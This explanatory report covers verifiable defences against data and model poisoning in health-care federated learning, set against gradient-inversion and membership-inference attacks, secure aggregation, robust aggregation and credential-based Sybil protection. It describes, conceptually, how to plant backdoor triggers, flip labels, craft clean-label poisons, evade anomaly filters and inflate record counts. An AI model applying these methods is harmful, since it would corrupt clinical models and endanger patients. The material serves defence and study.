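# Verifiable defences against data poisoning in federated learning for health care

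## How hospitals train a model together, and what a check can certify

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with several separate owners. Each owner trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back only the numbers that training produced, which a server combines into a shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They wanted to train models for phones, such as next-word predictors, without uploading what people type. Hospitals could use a similar method because a good medical model needs more patients than most of them see, and privacy rules make pooling records slow or impossible. Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues note in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (2026) that the United States had over two million new cancer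 cases in 2025, but even California, the state with the most, sees only a tenth of them. For a rare disease, every hospital may have too few patients.

Federated learning protects records by keeping them with each participant (a hospital, clinic or device that trains on its own data), so nobody else can check them. A participant can train on false records or send numbers that no training produced, and the aggregator (the server that combines the participants' contributions) receives a long list of numbers either way. A defence is verifiable if it leaves evidence that somebody else can check, such as a signature, a log entry or a mathematical proof. Such evidence establishes a specific claim, which is often narrower than "this hospital's contribution is sound".

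### One round of federated averaging

A model is a list of adjustable numbers, its parameters, often many millions of them. Federated averaging, the method of McMahan and colleagues, adjusts them in rounds:

1. The aggregator sends the current parameters to the participants. With phones it picks a random fraction of them each time. Hospital federations are small enough to include everybody, as did the four training centres in Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026), *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*.
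2. Each participant works through its own records in small batches. For each batch it computes the gradient, which is the direction in which changing the parameters would increase the model's error fastest, and moves the parameters a small step the opposite way. It may pass over its records once or several times.
3. The participant sends back its new parameters, or the change in them. Either one is its update. It also declares how many records it trained on.
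4. The aggregator takes a weighted average, and the next round starts from the result.

If participant $k$ declares $n_k$ records, all $K$ participants together declare $n$, and $w^k_{t+1}$ stands for the parameters that participant $k$ sends back in round $t$, the new shared model is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}.$$

McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging two trained models gives a usable one by training two small networks on handwritten digits, each on a different set of 600 images. The averaged model performed badly when the networks started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it had a markedly lower error on the full training set than either network alone. Every round of federated averaging therefore starts all the models from the same parameters. The method works less well on non-identical data, where hospitals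 differ in patients, equipment and labelling, though the review *Safeguarding biomedical AI* still calls it the baseline for the field.

Suppose the model has a single parameter and three hospitals declare 1,000, 1,000 and 8,000 records, which gives them weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Training raises the parameter by 1 at each of the two small hospitals and lowers it by 1 at the large one, so the weighted average change is 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.6. The parameter falls even though it rose at two of the three hospitals. This is reasonable if the third hospital really has 8,000 records, since most of the evidence is there. But if it has only 1,000 and lied, the weights should have been equal and the average change about +0.33, so the false count alone reversed the direction of training. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) describes this attack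 and notes that the aggregator has neither the authority nor the means to count any hospital's records.

A small hospital can also shift the average by sending an extreme update. If the other two hospitals both send 1, a hospital with a weight of 0.1 can still force the average to −0.6 by sending −15. That update is easy to spot beside the others, but only if someone can see the individual updates.

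Researchers classify attacks like these two by what the attacker falsifies. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts training records or labels, for instance by marking scans with tumours as healthy, so that the trained model makes mistakes. In model poisoning, the attacker sends a crafted update instead of one produced by honest training. Either method can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that makes the model err only when a chosen pattern is present, such as a small mark in the corner of an image. Ordinary testing does not detect the backdoor because the model performs normally on inputs without the pattern.

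Liang, Wang and colleagues (2023) report in *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* that researchers regard model poisoning as a graver threat than data poisoning, because the attacker chooses the parameters freely, whereas corrupted data can influence them only through training. Data poisoning is harder to check for, however, because the attacker may run the training computation correctly on corrupted data. In model poisoning, the computation did not happen as claimed, which a check may be able to detect.

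The hard case for most defences is the insider, a legitimate, admitted participant that sends poisoned updates. The harm may also be unintentional. Liang and colleagues include among insiders participants who passively train on poisoned data, and Ellrott and colleagues point out that honest differences between sites can skew a shared model in much the same way as an attack.

### What an update gives away

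The aggregator cannot safely publish all the updates for everyone to check for the −15, because an update can reveal the data used to compute it. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that, for a simple model whose inputs are word counts, the non-zero entries of the gradient correspond exactly to the words the user typed.

The same reasoning applies well beyond word counts. A neuron in the first layer of a network multiplies a record $x$ by weights $W$, adds a constant $b$ (the bias), and passes the result on if it is positive. For a single record that activates the neuron, the gradient for the weights equals $g \cdot x$, where $g$ is the gradient for the bias. The update contains both gradients, so an attacker can recover the complete record $x$ by dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient. When the participant trains on a batch, the same division gives a weighted mixture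 of all the records that activated the neuron, which the attacker must then separate.

*No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed how an aggregator willing to tamper with the model can unmix the records. The aggregator gives many neurons the same weights but different biases, which cuts the space of possible records into parallel slices. It keeps cutting until an algebraic test certifies that a slice contains exactly one record. The attack recovered exact records from tables of numbers, along with the value the model was learning to predict. People had thought such data comparatively safe because a wrong reconstruction looks as plausible as a right one. The attack assumes that participants load whatever parameters they receive and answer with a single gradient step over their full batch.

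Clinical text can leak too. In *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports*, Parampottupadam, Martínez Mora and colleagues (2026) simulated six participants training a small language model on public, de-identified reports, and had the aggregator secretly add a module to the model before distributing it. They exactly reconstructed 27% to 75% of 32-token passages (a token is a word or part of one). Batch size mattered most. On discharge summaries, the rate fell from 65–70% with batches of 64 passages to about 28% with batches of 256. As they acknowledge, this is a worst case. The module made the model 1.4% larger, so a hospital that compared the model it received with a published reference would notice the addition.

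The evidence on images is much more reassuring when the aggregator is "honest but curious", meaning that it follows the protocol but studies what it receives. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) attacked a range of modern image classifiers and object detectors. They concluded that reconstruction is improbable in the configurations people would deploy, even when the batch is a single image. They excluded attackers who have a generative model of similar images, and they leave open whether the result holds for other kinds of data. Raggio and colleagues found something similar for models that turn brain MRI into synthetic CT scans for radiotherapy planning. Their reconstructions showed the coarse shape of a head but no identifiable detail.

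The same federation did badly at hiding a smaller piece of information, whether a given patient's scans were in a given hospital's training set. Inferring this is called membership inference, and it can be damaging by itself if the training set consists of, say, people with brain tumours. The attack compares the direction of a hospital's update with the direction in which the candidate scan alone would push the model, using the other hospitals' updates as a baseline. Raggio and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a method ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) The attacker in this test already had the scans and wanted only to know where they had been used.

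Regulators have acted on the risk of a leak alone. In a Swedish pilot described by Valadi and colleagues, two health-care providers trained models to predict readmission after heart failure. The Swedish data protection authority concluded that the parameters each provider sent might expose sensitive information to the other, and the project was not extended. The authority has since softened its position, provided that projects assess their specific risks. But a hospital deciding whether to join cannot assume that the aggregator will always behave properly, so the sensible default is to treat an update almost like patient data.

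### Hiding the updates, and what the aggregator loses

The standard remedy is secure aggregation, a protocol that lets the aggregator see the sum of the updates but no single update. The usual design comes from Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*. Suppose two hospitals hold the values 5 and 7, and privately agree on a random number, 100. The first adds it to its value and sends 105, and the second subtracts it and sends −93. The aggregator adds the two numbers it receives and gets the correct total, 12, without seeing either hospital's value.

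With more participants, every pair agrees on its own mask, and each participant $u$ sends

$$y_u = x_u + \sum_{v>u} s_{u,v} - \sum_{v<u} s_{v,u} \pmod R,$$

where $x_u$ is its true value and $s_{u,v}$ is the mask that it shares with $v$. Every mask occurs once with a plus and once with a minus, so they all cancel in the sum. The "mod $R$" means that totals wrap round at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock, and it makes each masked value look uniformly random. For a weighted average, each participant multiplies its update by its record count before masking, and sends the count under a mask as well.

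Most of the engineering deals with participants who drop out partway through, because their masks then fail to cancel. Bonawitz and colleagues have each participant split the key behind its masks into shares and give one to every other participant, so that a large enough group can rebuild the missing masks. But an aggregator could falsely declare a participant absent, collect the shares, and strip the masks from an update it has received. To prevent this, each participant adds a second mask of its own, and honest participants release shares for only one of that participant's two masks, never both.

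For about a thousand users with a million 16-bit numbers each, the protocol sends 1.73 times as much data as sending the numbers unprotected. Dropouts also add computing time. With 500 users and 100,000 numbers, the aggregator's computing time rose from 2 seconds to 62 when a tenth of the users dropped out. In a later variant, SecAgg+, each participant shares masks with only a few others. According to *DisAgg* (2026), the total overhead then grows only slightly faster than the number of participants, rather than with its square. Raggio and colleagues ran SecAgg+ with four hospitals and found no measurable overhead.

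It also mostly worked. The AUC for membership inference dropped to between 0.23 and 0.56, and the synthetic scans were as good as before. Raggio and colleagues describe these values as near random, which is fair for three of the hospitals. The 0.23 is odd, because reversing the ranking would give an AUC of 0.77. Masking also has a limit that no cryptography can remove. With only two participants, as in the Swedish pilot, whoever sent the 5 and later sees the total of 12 can work out that the other sent 7.

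Masking also prevents the aggregator from inspecting each hospital's values. If the hospital with the 7 submits 700 instead, the masked value is 600, which looks as random as −93. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledged that their protocol does not check that inputs are well formed. They noted that a wildly wrong total would be noticeable, but a participant that doubled its real values might go undetected. *SAFELearning* (2021) adds that the aggregator often has no test data of its own with which to detect the damage.

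It is also hard to add a filter for poisoned updates, because rules that limit the influence of unusual updates have to compare updates with one another, and comparisons are slow when the values are hidden. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) explain in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* that the program must take the same steps whatever the data are, since a shortcut taken only for some values would reveal something about them. Sorting a list or finding a median, which is easy with visible values, therefore becomes slow. Their own system avoids this difficulty by letting the aggregator see every update, so it gives up privacy from the aggregator but still resists poisoned updates and proves to outsiders that the aggregator did its job.

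### Hashes, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Three tools recur in attempts to check something without seeing it.

A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file, and it changes if a single character of the file changes. Ellrott and colleagues recommend labelling versions of data and code with hashes, so that a federation can later tell exactly what went into a model. A hash is a poor way to keep a file secret, though. If the file contains only "yes" or "no", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches.

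A commitment fixes this by mixing in a random number. It keeps the sender's number secret until the sender reveals it, and the sender cannot change the number in the meantime. Lesaignoux and colleagues use the Pedersen commitment, $c = m \cdot G + o \cdot H$, where $m$ is the hidden number, $o$ is the random one, and $G$ and $H$ are fixed public elements of a mathematical group in which multiplying is easy and undoing it is infeasible. To open the commitment, the sender reveals $m$ and $o$, and everyone recomputes $c$ to check them. Adding two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their hidden numbers. For example, a commitment to 5 plus a commitment to 7 is a commitment to 12, so it is possible to check a total against contributions that are still hidden.

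A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. A hospital could prove that its hidden number lies between −1 and 1 without revealing the number. An honest prover can always convince the verifier, while a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of doing so. Bonawitz and colleagues proposed such proofs in 2017 as a solution to malformed inputs but did not pursue them because even one would have required more resources than the rest of their protocol combined. Proofs have since become much more efficient. Lesaignoux and colleagues generate and verify theirs within minutes at the scale they tested.

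None of these tools can verify that the data a hospital commits to is accurate. A hospital can commit to a false label as easily as to a true one, and every proof about the commitment will still be valid.

### Six things a check may certify

"Verified" can therefore mean at least six different things about a federation. They are separate, and a system can deliver one without the others.

1. Who sent an update. A digital signature settles this, because only the holder of a secret key can produce it and anyone can check it against the matching public key, provided that somebody has tied the key to a real hospital. Bonawitz and colleagues need such a registry for their own protocol, since otherwise the aggregator could pose as all the other participants and collect the shares of one victim's masks. A registry with real admission checks also hinders Sybils, the false identities that a single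 attacker runs. It does nothing about an insider who signs a poisoned update with a genuine key.

2. That nobody altered the record of the update. A hash in a log that several parties keep will show any later change. The log preserves a poisoned update as faithfully as a good one, which is useful mainly afterwards, when a model has started to err and someone wants to know where it went wrong.

3. That the update obeys a limit. Typically the limit is on its norm, the length of the update treated as a vector. In the three-hospital example, a limit of 1 stops the −15. The −1 from the hospital with the doubtful 8,000 records passes, being exactly as long as the honest updates.

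4. That the participant ran the training as agreed, which means starting from the shared model and running the agreed program on a dataset it had committed to. This is a much stronger claim than a limit. An invented update no longer passes unless the attacker can find records that would have produced it. A hospital that swaps its labels, commits to the swapped file and then trains on it correctly will pass.

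5. That the aggregator ran the aggregation as agreed. Here the suspect is the server, and participants ordinarily have no way to check its work, as *Repurposing Backdoors for Good* (2026) observes. Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators*, let them check the result while the updates stay masked. Lesaignoux and colleagues go further in one respect and prove that the aggregator also applied its filter for suspicious updates correctly. Applied to the example, a certificate of correct averaging would confirm that −0.6 is the right average of 1, 1 and −1 under the declared weights, whether or not the 8,000 patients exist.

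6. That the data are true: the patients are real, the scans are theirs, and the labels match what they had. Signatures, hashes and proofs all operate on files, and whether a file agrees with a patient is not a property of the file. A hospital can commit to a table of 8,000 rows and prove that it has 8,000 rows, and most of them may still be lightly edited copies of the same thousand people. Evidence on this point has to come from someone who can compare the records with the patients, or with a source the hospital does not control. An auditor might pull a sample of charts. A laboratory might sign its results before the hospital receives them, though its signature would vouch for where a result came from and not for whose blood was in the tube.

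## What poisoned participants do to medical models

Many people and machines contribute to the records that a hospital trains on, and any of them can introduce false ones. Abtahi (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, identifies radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts, research coordinators and the people who document visits in the electronic record. Their jobs let them add or edit training data, so they don't have to break into the hospital's systems. A hospital that trains honestly on false records then sends a poisoned update under its own valid signature.

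An outsider needs a way to corrupt the training data. An intruder in the archive that stores a hospital's scans could alter images on their way to the training program. If a federation trains on heart rhythms from wristbands, someone who copies a wristband's credentials can send fake rhythms. Abtahi also imagines a scheme with no computer intrusion, in which an attacker pays 200 to 500 people to attend appointments over 12 to 18 months and recite scripted symptoms. The records would accurately report what these people said, but their histories would be false. Abtahi puts the cost at $20,000 to $200,000, but rates confidence in this scenario as low and presents all the scenarios as threat models, not documented incidents. According to *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), the Health Sector Coordinating Council's cybersecurity group, which represents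 more than 400 organisations, named model poisoning as a threat in guidance in November 2025.

Honest mistakes can do the same damage as deliberate poisoning. *Byzantine robust federated learning for heterogeneous brain MRI* (Karami, Kebriaei and colleagues, 2026) lists scanner faults, poor calibration, scarce labels and errors in data preparation among the causes of harmful updates. Suppose a federation codes malignant tumours as 1 and benign ones as 0, and one hospital's software exports them the other way round. Every label from that hospital is wrong, and its update is the same as if a saboteur had flipped them all. Inspecting the update may show that something is wrong, but not whether it was deliberate.

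### Wrong labels, altered images and hidden triggers

The simplest kind of data poisoning is label flipping. The attacker changes the labels on records but not the records themselves, for example by marking confirmed melanomas as benign. Flipping labels at random mostly makes the model worse at everything. Swapping the labels of two chosen classes trains it to make a specific mistake, which can be harder to notice. If 50 of 1,000 test scans show a tumour and the model misses all 50 but classifies the rest correctly, it is still right 95% of the time. *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in Split Federated Learning* makes the same point about heartbeat classifiers, where an attacker can degrade performance on one class while lowering overall accuracy less than an indiscriminate attack would.

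A doctor who compares the images with their labels could catch a flipped label but would miss clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker keeps the labels correct and alters the images. To make a model classify a particular melanoma as benign, for example, the attacker takes photographs of benign moles and adjusts their pixels, too slightly for a dermatologist to notice, until the network's internal representation of them resembles its representation of the melanoma. Training on these photographs with their correct label teaches the model to associate representations like these, including the melanoma's, with "benign". *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (2025) gives Nightshade, a technique that imperceptibly changes image textures, as an example of how poisoned images could make a model classify a malignant case as benign. However, Nightshade was designed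 to disrupt image generators, so its effect on diagnostic models needs separate evidence.

To plant a backdoor, an attacker could add a small bright square to the corner of some chest X-rays that show pneumonia and label them healthy. The model learns that the square means "healthy". Abtahi warns that if the trigger were instead tied to a demographic group, the errors would look like a familiar disparity in care, and investigators might not suspect sabotage for months. Backdoor and clean-label attacks overlap, since some backdoors leave the labels correct. Liang and colleagues use "clean label" for backdoor attacks in general.

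Abtahi concludes from earlier laboratory studies that 100 to 500 poisoned records are enough to plant a backdoor, however large the dataset. Abtahi's explanation is that a model typically passes over its data three to five times, so 250 poisoned records give it 750 to 1,250 exposures to the false pattern, regardless of the number of clean records. Many of those studies used standard image and text benchmarks, though, and a federation also combines changes from many participants. If 50 hospitals have equal weights, the aggregator adds only a fiftieth of the poisoned hospital's change in each round, while changes from the 49 honest hospitals move the model in other directions. Even so, Abtahi cites a simulation in which one malicious participant, with 250 poisoned records out of 10,000, planted a backdoor that worked at least 60% of the time in a shared language model. Dilution is therefore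 not a reliable defence, although the damage can't be predicted from the number of poisoned records alone.

### Poisoned heartbeats

In *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, Raza, Li and colleagues (2022) tested four data attacks and four model attacks on two kinds of health data. One was the MIT-BIH arrhythmia collection, which has 109,446 samples from the heart recordings of 47 people, sorted into five classes of heartbeat. The other came from motion sensors and covered 14 everyday activities, such as walking and brushing teeth. They simulated three devices, one of them malicious. Each honest device had 40–50% fewer examples of some class than the others, while the attacker had equal numbers of every class.

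Their detector needs a public dataset that everyone trusts. The server trains a reference model on it and records the activity in the model's last hidden layer. A second model, the auditor, learns what that activity normally looks like. When an update arrives, the server loads it into the reference model, runs public test records through it, and counts the percentage that the auditor finds abnormal. It discards the update if this percentage exceeds

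$$P = h_{\text{test}} + |h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{train}}|,$$

where $h_{\text{test}}$ and $h_{\text{train}}$ are the percentages for the clean reference model on the public test and training records. For heartbeats, $h_{\text{test}}$ was 15 and the difference was 10, which gave a limit of 25. The percentages for the data attacks were:

| Attack on the heartbeat data | Honest device 1 | Honest device 2 | Attacker |
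|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 14.5 | 19.0 | 100 |
| Random labels and noisy signals | 10.2 | 14.5 | 100 |
| Two classes swapped | 12.1 | 21.3 | 47.7 |
| Noisy signals | 13.3 | 22.1 | 100 |

The detector caught every attack, including those on the motion data and those that altered the model directly. Swapping classes came closest to going undetected, and a saboteur with a specific clinical aim would choose that attack. An attacker who swapped only some of the labels would presumably score even lower. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses "small" poisoning that stays below the limit, and they did not test attacks designed to evade it. For the undefended model, they chart only overall accuracy, which fell sharply, and do not give results by class.

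For a sense of scale, *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in Split Federated Learning* reports that an untargeted attack by 40% of participants reduced accuracy on a heartbeat dataset from 88.89% to 26.50%. (In split federated learning, each participant trains only the first part of the model and a server trains the rest.)

Raza and colleagues' detector has two drawbacks for hospitals. The server must see each update separately, which secure aggregation prevents. The public dataset must also represent every class, so the method does not suit rare diseases or fast-changing viruses, as they point out. But rare diseases are one of the main reasons hospitals federate.

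### Poisoned images

In *Secure yet fragile*, Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in a federation of five participants that classified medical images. They used three public collections of small images: colorectal tissue in nine classes, organs on CT in eleven, and kidney cells in eight. One class made up most of each participant's data. The participants trained for 50 rounds on top of CLIP, a pre-trained model that links images with text.

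Under federated averaging, the backdoor produced the attacker's chosen answer on 99.93% of colorectal tissue images with the trigger and on all kidney cell images with it. But accuracy on clean images fell from 84.74% to 18.69% for colorectal tissue and from 58.96% to 32.07% for kidney cells. A different training method gave exactly the same accuracy and 100% attack success rate on kidney cells, most likely because both models had started giving every image the same label. If so, the attacker had made the model useless, and any hospital that tried it on a few of its own patients would have noticed.

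The results are more worrying for FedProx, a variant of federated averaging that penalises local models for drifting far from the shared one. On kidney cells, clean accuracy fell by only 1 to 2.5 percentage points, from a modest 46%, while the trigger worked on more than 99% of images. On colorectal tissue, clean accuracy did not fall, and the trigger worked about half the time. The attack visibly damaged the FedProx model only on organ scans, where its accuracy fell from 76% to between 61% and 65%. Fime and colleagues do not state the share of poisoned images alongside these results, so the attack is hard to compare with others.

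Raggio and colleagues used real hospital data and a cruder attack. In their MRI-to-CT federation, they poisoned one of the four centres at a time by blending its images with random noise, then measured the error on patients from a fifth centre that had taken no part in training. The error is in Hounsfield units, the density scale of CT, on which air is −1,000 and water is 0. They compared ordinary averaging with taking the median of the centres' values for each parameter. The median is a simple form of robust aggregation, a rule for combining updates that limits the influence of unusual ones.

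| Poisoned centre | Patients | Averaging, 100% noise | Median, 100% noise | Averaging, 10% noise | Median, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 107 | 109 | 107 | 109 |
| A | 15 | 192 | 115 | 111 | 111 |
| B | 14 | 223 | 111 | 104 | 108 |
| C | 21 | 624 | 124 | 119 | 109 |
| D | 29 | 787 | 131 | 121 | 109 |

A single centre that trained on pure noise made the averaged model useless, and the larger centres did far more damage. Using the median instead of the average prevented most of this damage. At 10% noise, the effect of poisoning is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, and the averaged model did slightly better with centre B poisoned than with no poisoning. Raggio and colleagues warn that such small errors could carry over into radiation dose calculations, because routine quality checks mainly test whether the anatomy is plausible. The poisoning had no target class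 because the model produces whole images rather than diagnoses.

### Why honest hospitals can look like attackers

Non-identical data makes attackers harder to detect because a filter has to tolerate the honest differences between hospitals. Suppose four honest hospitals would change a parameter by 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.07. An attacker who stays within one standard deviation of the mean can send 0.93, which lowers the average of all five only to 0.99. Now suppose the hospitals' patients differ more, and the honest changes are −1.0, 0.5, 1.5 and 3.0. The mean is still 1, but the standard deviation is about 1.46. The attacker can now send −0.46 and lower the average to 0.71, a shift about twenty times as large. The attacker's value is still closer to the mean than two of the honest values are, so a filter that discarded the most extreme value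 would discard an honest one.

Researchers call this attack "A Little Is Enough". The attacker must estimate the honest mean and spread. The attack does not always work in small groups. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, found that with four or six hospitals and one attacker, the original formula has the attacker send exactly the mean, which is harmless. Malkani therefore also tested a version with the distance fixed at one standard deviation. *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats* describes CollaPois, a backdoor attack in which attackers work together and exploit the differences between participants to get past existing defences.

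Better detectors help more against conspicuous attacks than against wrong labels. Karami and colleagues combined six signals for each update, including its length, direction and estimated contribution to accuracy. They tested the method on several datasets, including 6,983 brain scans from an Alzheimer's collection divided among ten simulated sites. They measured detection by F1, which combines the share of attackers caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and for which 1 is perfect. F1 was at least 0.98 for updates that the attacker had multiplied by a large factor, but below 0.50 for flipped labels, which means that the detector missed more than half the attackers or that more than half its alarms were false. In a milder test, with three of the ten sites malicious and half of their labels flipped, the model still averaged about 94% accuracy on unevenly divided Alzheimer's scans.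 Attacks that are hard to detect may thus do little harm overall, but average accuracy doesn't show how much they harm a single targeted class.

Honest hospitals with unusual patients are most at risk of being wrongly flagged as poisoners. In a federation of general hospitals, a children's hospital may send the most extreme update every round because children's scans look different. If a filter keeps discarding its updates, the shared model never learns to read children's scans.

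Malkani tested how existing rules treat such hospitals, using data from real institutions instead of an artificial split: four hospitals with heart-disease records, six centres with photographs of skin lesions, and six regions with cancer survival data. Several standard robust rules, including the median, gave the least influence to whichever hospital sent the most atypical updates. In the heart federation, this was the Swiss hospital, with only 6% of the training records. In the other two federations, larger institutions tended to lose influence.

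There is little evidence on how often a screen wrongly excludes an honest participant outright. In Raza and colleagues' tests, the honest devices stayed below the limit in all 32 published readings, a false-exclusion rate of zero. But there were only two honest devices, and their data came from randomly dividing the same datasets, so the result is weak evidence of how a screen would treat a children's hospital, whose patients differ from those at other hospitals. Malkani's rules mostly reduce a hospital's influence instead of removing it, so they give no exclusion rate.

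Malkani paired every simulated attack with a run in which the attacking hospital was absent, to separate the harm done by the poisoned updates from the loss of that hospital's honest data. When the largest hospital attacked a federation that used robust rules based on the number of hospitals, most of the harm came from losing its honest data. That loss lowered accuracy by 15.0 to 19.1 percentage points on heart disease and 7.5 to 10.4 points on skin lesions. The poisoned updates accounted for less than 3 points on heart disease and 2.3 to 3.8 on skin lesions. A screen that wrongly excluded the largest hospital could therefore do more damage than an attack by that hospital which the robust rule had contained.

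### From millions of phones to ten hospitals

These experiments strongly favour the attacker, and researchers disagree about how well the results apply to working systems. In 2022 Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that production federations resist poisoning better than earlier papers had implied. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, reach a similar conclusion about earlier experiments but still regard backdoors as a real threat.

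The researchers simulated 100 participants, of whom 1–10% were malicious, and had the server choose ten at random in each round. To make the conditions realistic, they varied the participants' data, computing power and connections. Attackers could not see honest updates or scale up their own to gain influence. Several backdoors worked almost every time on many datasets under the idealised conditions common in research, but under the realistic ones, success depended heavily on the attack and the data. On Texas100, a set of hospital discharge records, three attacks had little success, while one called EdgeCase was consistently effective. EdgeCase targets unusual inputs that few honest participants have, which in medicine would presumably come from patients with rare conditions.

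Chen and colleagues argue against the older experiments largely on the grounds that the server selects participants at random. If it chooses ten of 100 phones in each round, the chance that it picks a given phone five times in a row is one in 100,000. An attacker must control 71 of the phones to have a 99% chance that at least four are among the ten chosen. Random selection doesn't protect a federation of ten hospitals, because every hospital usually takes part in every round.

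The argument that attackers control only a small share of participants is also weaker for hospitals than for phones. Taking over 1% of a million phones means breaking into 10,000 devices, but one dishonest technician can poison a hospital's data. A single hospital makes up 10% of a ten-hospital federation, the top of the range that Chen and colleagues consider realistic, and 25% of a four-hospital federation. Its share of the data can be even larger. In the skin-lesion federation that Malkani studied, one centre had 53.4% of the training images. If the median weights each hospital by its number of records, a hospital with more than half of the records determines every parameter by itself. A dishonest hospital could gain that control by overstating its record count.

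Chen and colleagues' other points apply better to hospitals. A hospital doesn't normally see the others' updates, so attacks that require them are as unrealistic for hospitals as for phones, except in a federation of two like the Swedish pilot. Chen and colleagues also argue that a backdoor is poor if it ruins ordinary accuracy or works in only some rounds. This applies at least as strongly to hospitals, which can test each new model on their own patients. The argument is a good reason to discount the near-perfect success rates that Fime and colleagues found under federated averaging, but not the FedProx results on kidney cells.

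Chen and colleagues found that only three of the 14 federated learning platforms they surveyed list a robust aggregation rule. Some of the best-known rules also cannot work in small groups. Krum, which selects the update closest to its neighbours, needs at least five participants to withstand one attacker. Bulyan, a stricter related rule, needs seven, so neither is an option for Raggio and colleagues' four centres.

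Hospitals are few and know one another, so they can sign contracts, demand explanations and exclude a member that misbehaves. Creating a convincing fake hospital is also much harder than registering a fake phone. These conditions offer some protection against outsiders and Sybils, and may deter a hospital's management from cheating. They protect less against a technician who edits labels or software that exports them the wrong way round, because both operate inside a hospital that the others have good reason to trust.

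## Checking who takes part: the MIMIC-IV mortality study

The software that runs a federation identifies each participant by an account or a cryptographic key, and one person can generate thousands of keys. Fake hospitals are therefore easy to create unless somebody checks that each hospital exists. In a Sybil attack, a single attacker registers many such identities and sends an update from each, and the aggregator treats them as separate participants.

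Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) showed in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* that an attacker can need only two fake participants, called Sybils, to poison a model. Ten honest participants trained a model to read handwritten digits, each holding all the examples of a different digit. The researchers then added Sybils that trained on 1s labelled as 7s. One Sybil made the model read 35.9% of 1s as 7s, and two raised this to 96.2%, while accuracy on the other nine digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%. Two were enough because only one honest participant had any 1s. A federation's model would be just as vulnerable on a disease that only one of its hospitals treats.

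Public authorities license hospitals, a protection that phones lack. Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, built a system called TBFL that relies on this licensing. An authority issues digital credentials to hospitals, and a program on a blockchain accepts updates only from credential holders. They tested it on predicting deaths in hospital from MIMIC-IV, a large database of de-identified patient records. TBFL kept out every fake hospital but did not stop real hospitals from sending poisoned updates. When the two largest hospitals swapped the labels in their data, the averaged model ranked patients worse than random guessing. The model stayed accurate only when the aggregator took the median of the updates instead of the average.

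### From a licence to an admitted update

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers copy and check, so that no single operator can quietly change it. A smart contract is a program stored on the ledger that all those computers run in the same way. TBFL's contract, the registry, holds the list of authorised hospitals. Each hospital has a secret key and a public address derived from it, and the address serves as the hospital's identity. The procedure has four parts:

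1. **Issue.** The hospital shows its licence and accreditation to an issuer, such as a licensing board or health ministry. If the issuer is satisfied, it signs a credential that contains the hospital's address, the time of issue and an expiry date. The registry checks the signature and the dates, then authorises the address.
2. **Commitment.** In each round the hospital trains on its own records and sends the registry a hash of its update. The registry records the hash if the address is authorised and rejects it otherwise. Hashes all have the same length, so a larger model costs no more to register.
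3. **Matching.** The hospital sends the update itself to the aggregator privately. The aggregator hashes what it receives and discards the update unless the result matches the hash that the registry recorded for that hospital in that round.
4. **Revocation.** The issuer can cancel a hospital's credentials at any time. The registry then refuses any further hashes from that address, even in the same round, but an update that it has already admitted stays in that round's result.

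Anyone can read the credentials on a public ledger, so somebody could copy a revoked one and resubmit it. The registry prevents this by accepting only credentials issued after the latest revocation. But revocation does not remove what the model has already learned from the hospital. *TrustFLow*, by Romandini, Costagliola and colleagues, uses the same credential standards and extends revocation to models and data.

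Tertulino and colleagues prove that no update from an address without a valid credential can enter the shared model, on four assumptions:

- The issuer is honest, and nobody has stolen its signing key.
- The signatures and hash functions are secure.
- The ledger keeps its records intact and eventually includes every valid transaction.
- The aggregator follows the protocol and combines exactly the updates that the registry admitted in that round.

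The assumptions about the issuer and the aggregator are the most demanding. If a careless issuer gives credentials to fictitious clinics, Sybil attacks become possible again, although the ledger would show which addresses the issuer had authorised. A dishonest aggregator could add its own update, because the ledger does not link the shared model to the list of admitted updates. Detecting this would require either a proof that the aggregator combined the updates correctly or protected hardware.

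Fung and colleagues assumed instead that an attacker can get past identity checks by creating false accounts or taking over honest ones. For hospitals, a takeover is more plausible. Someone who steals a hospital's key can sign updates exactly as the hospital would, until the issuer finds out and revokes the credential.

### Five rules that look only at the updates

An aggregator can judge an update by its content instead of checking who sent it. Tertulino and colleagues compared TBFL with plain averaging and with five rules that work this way.

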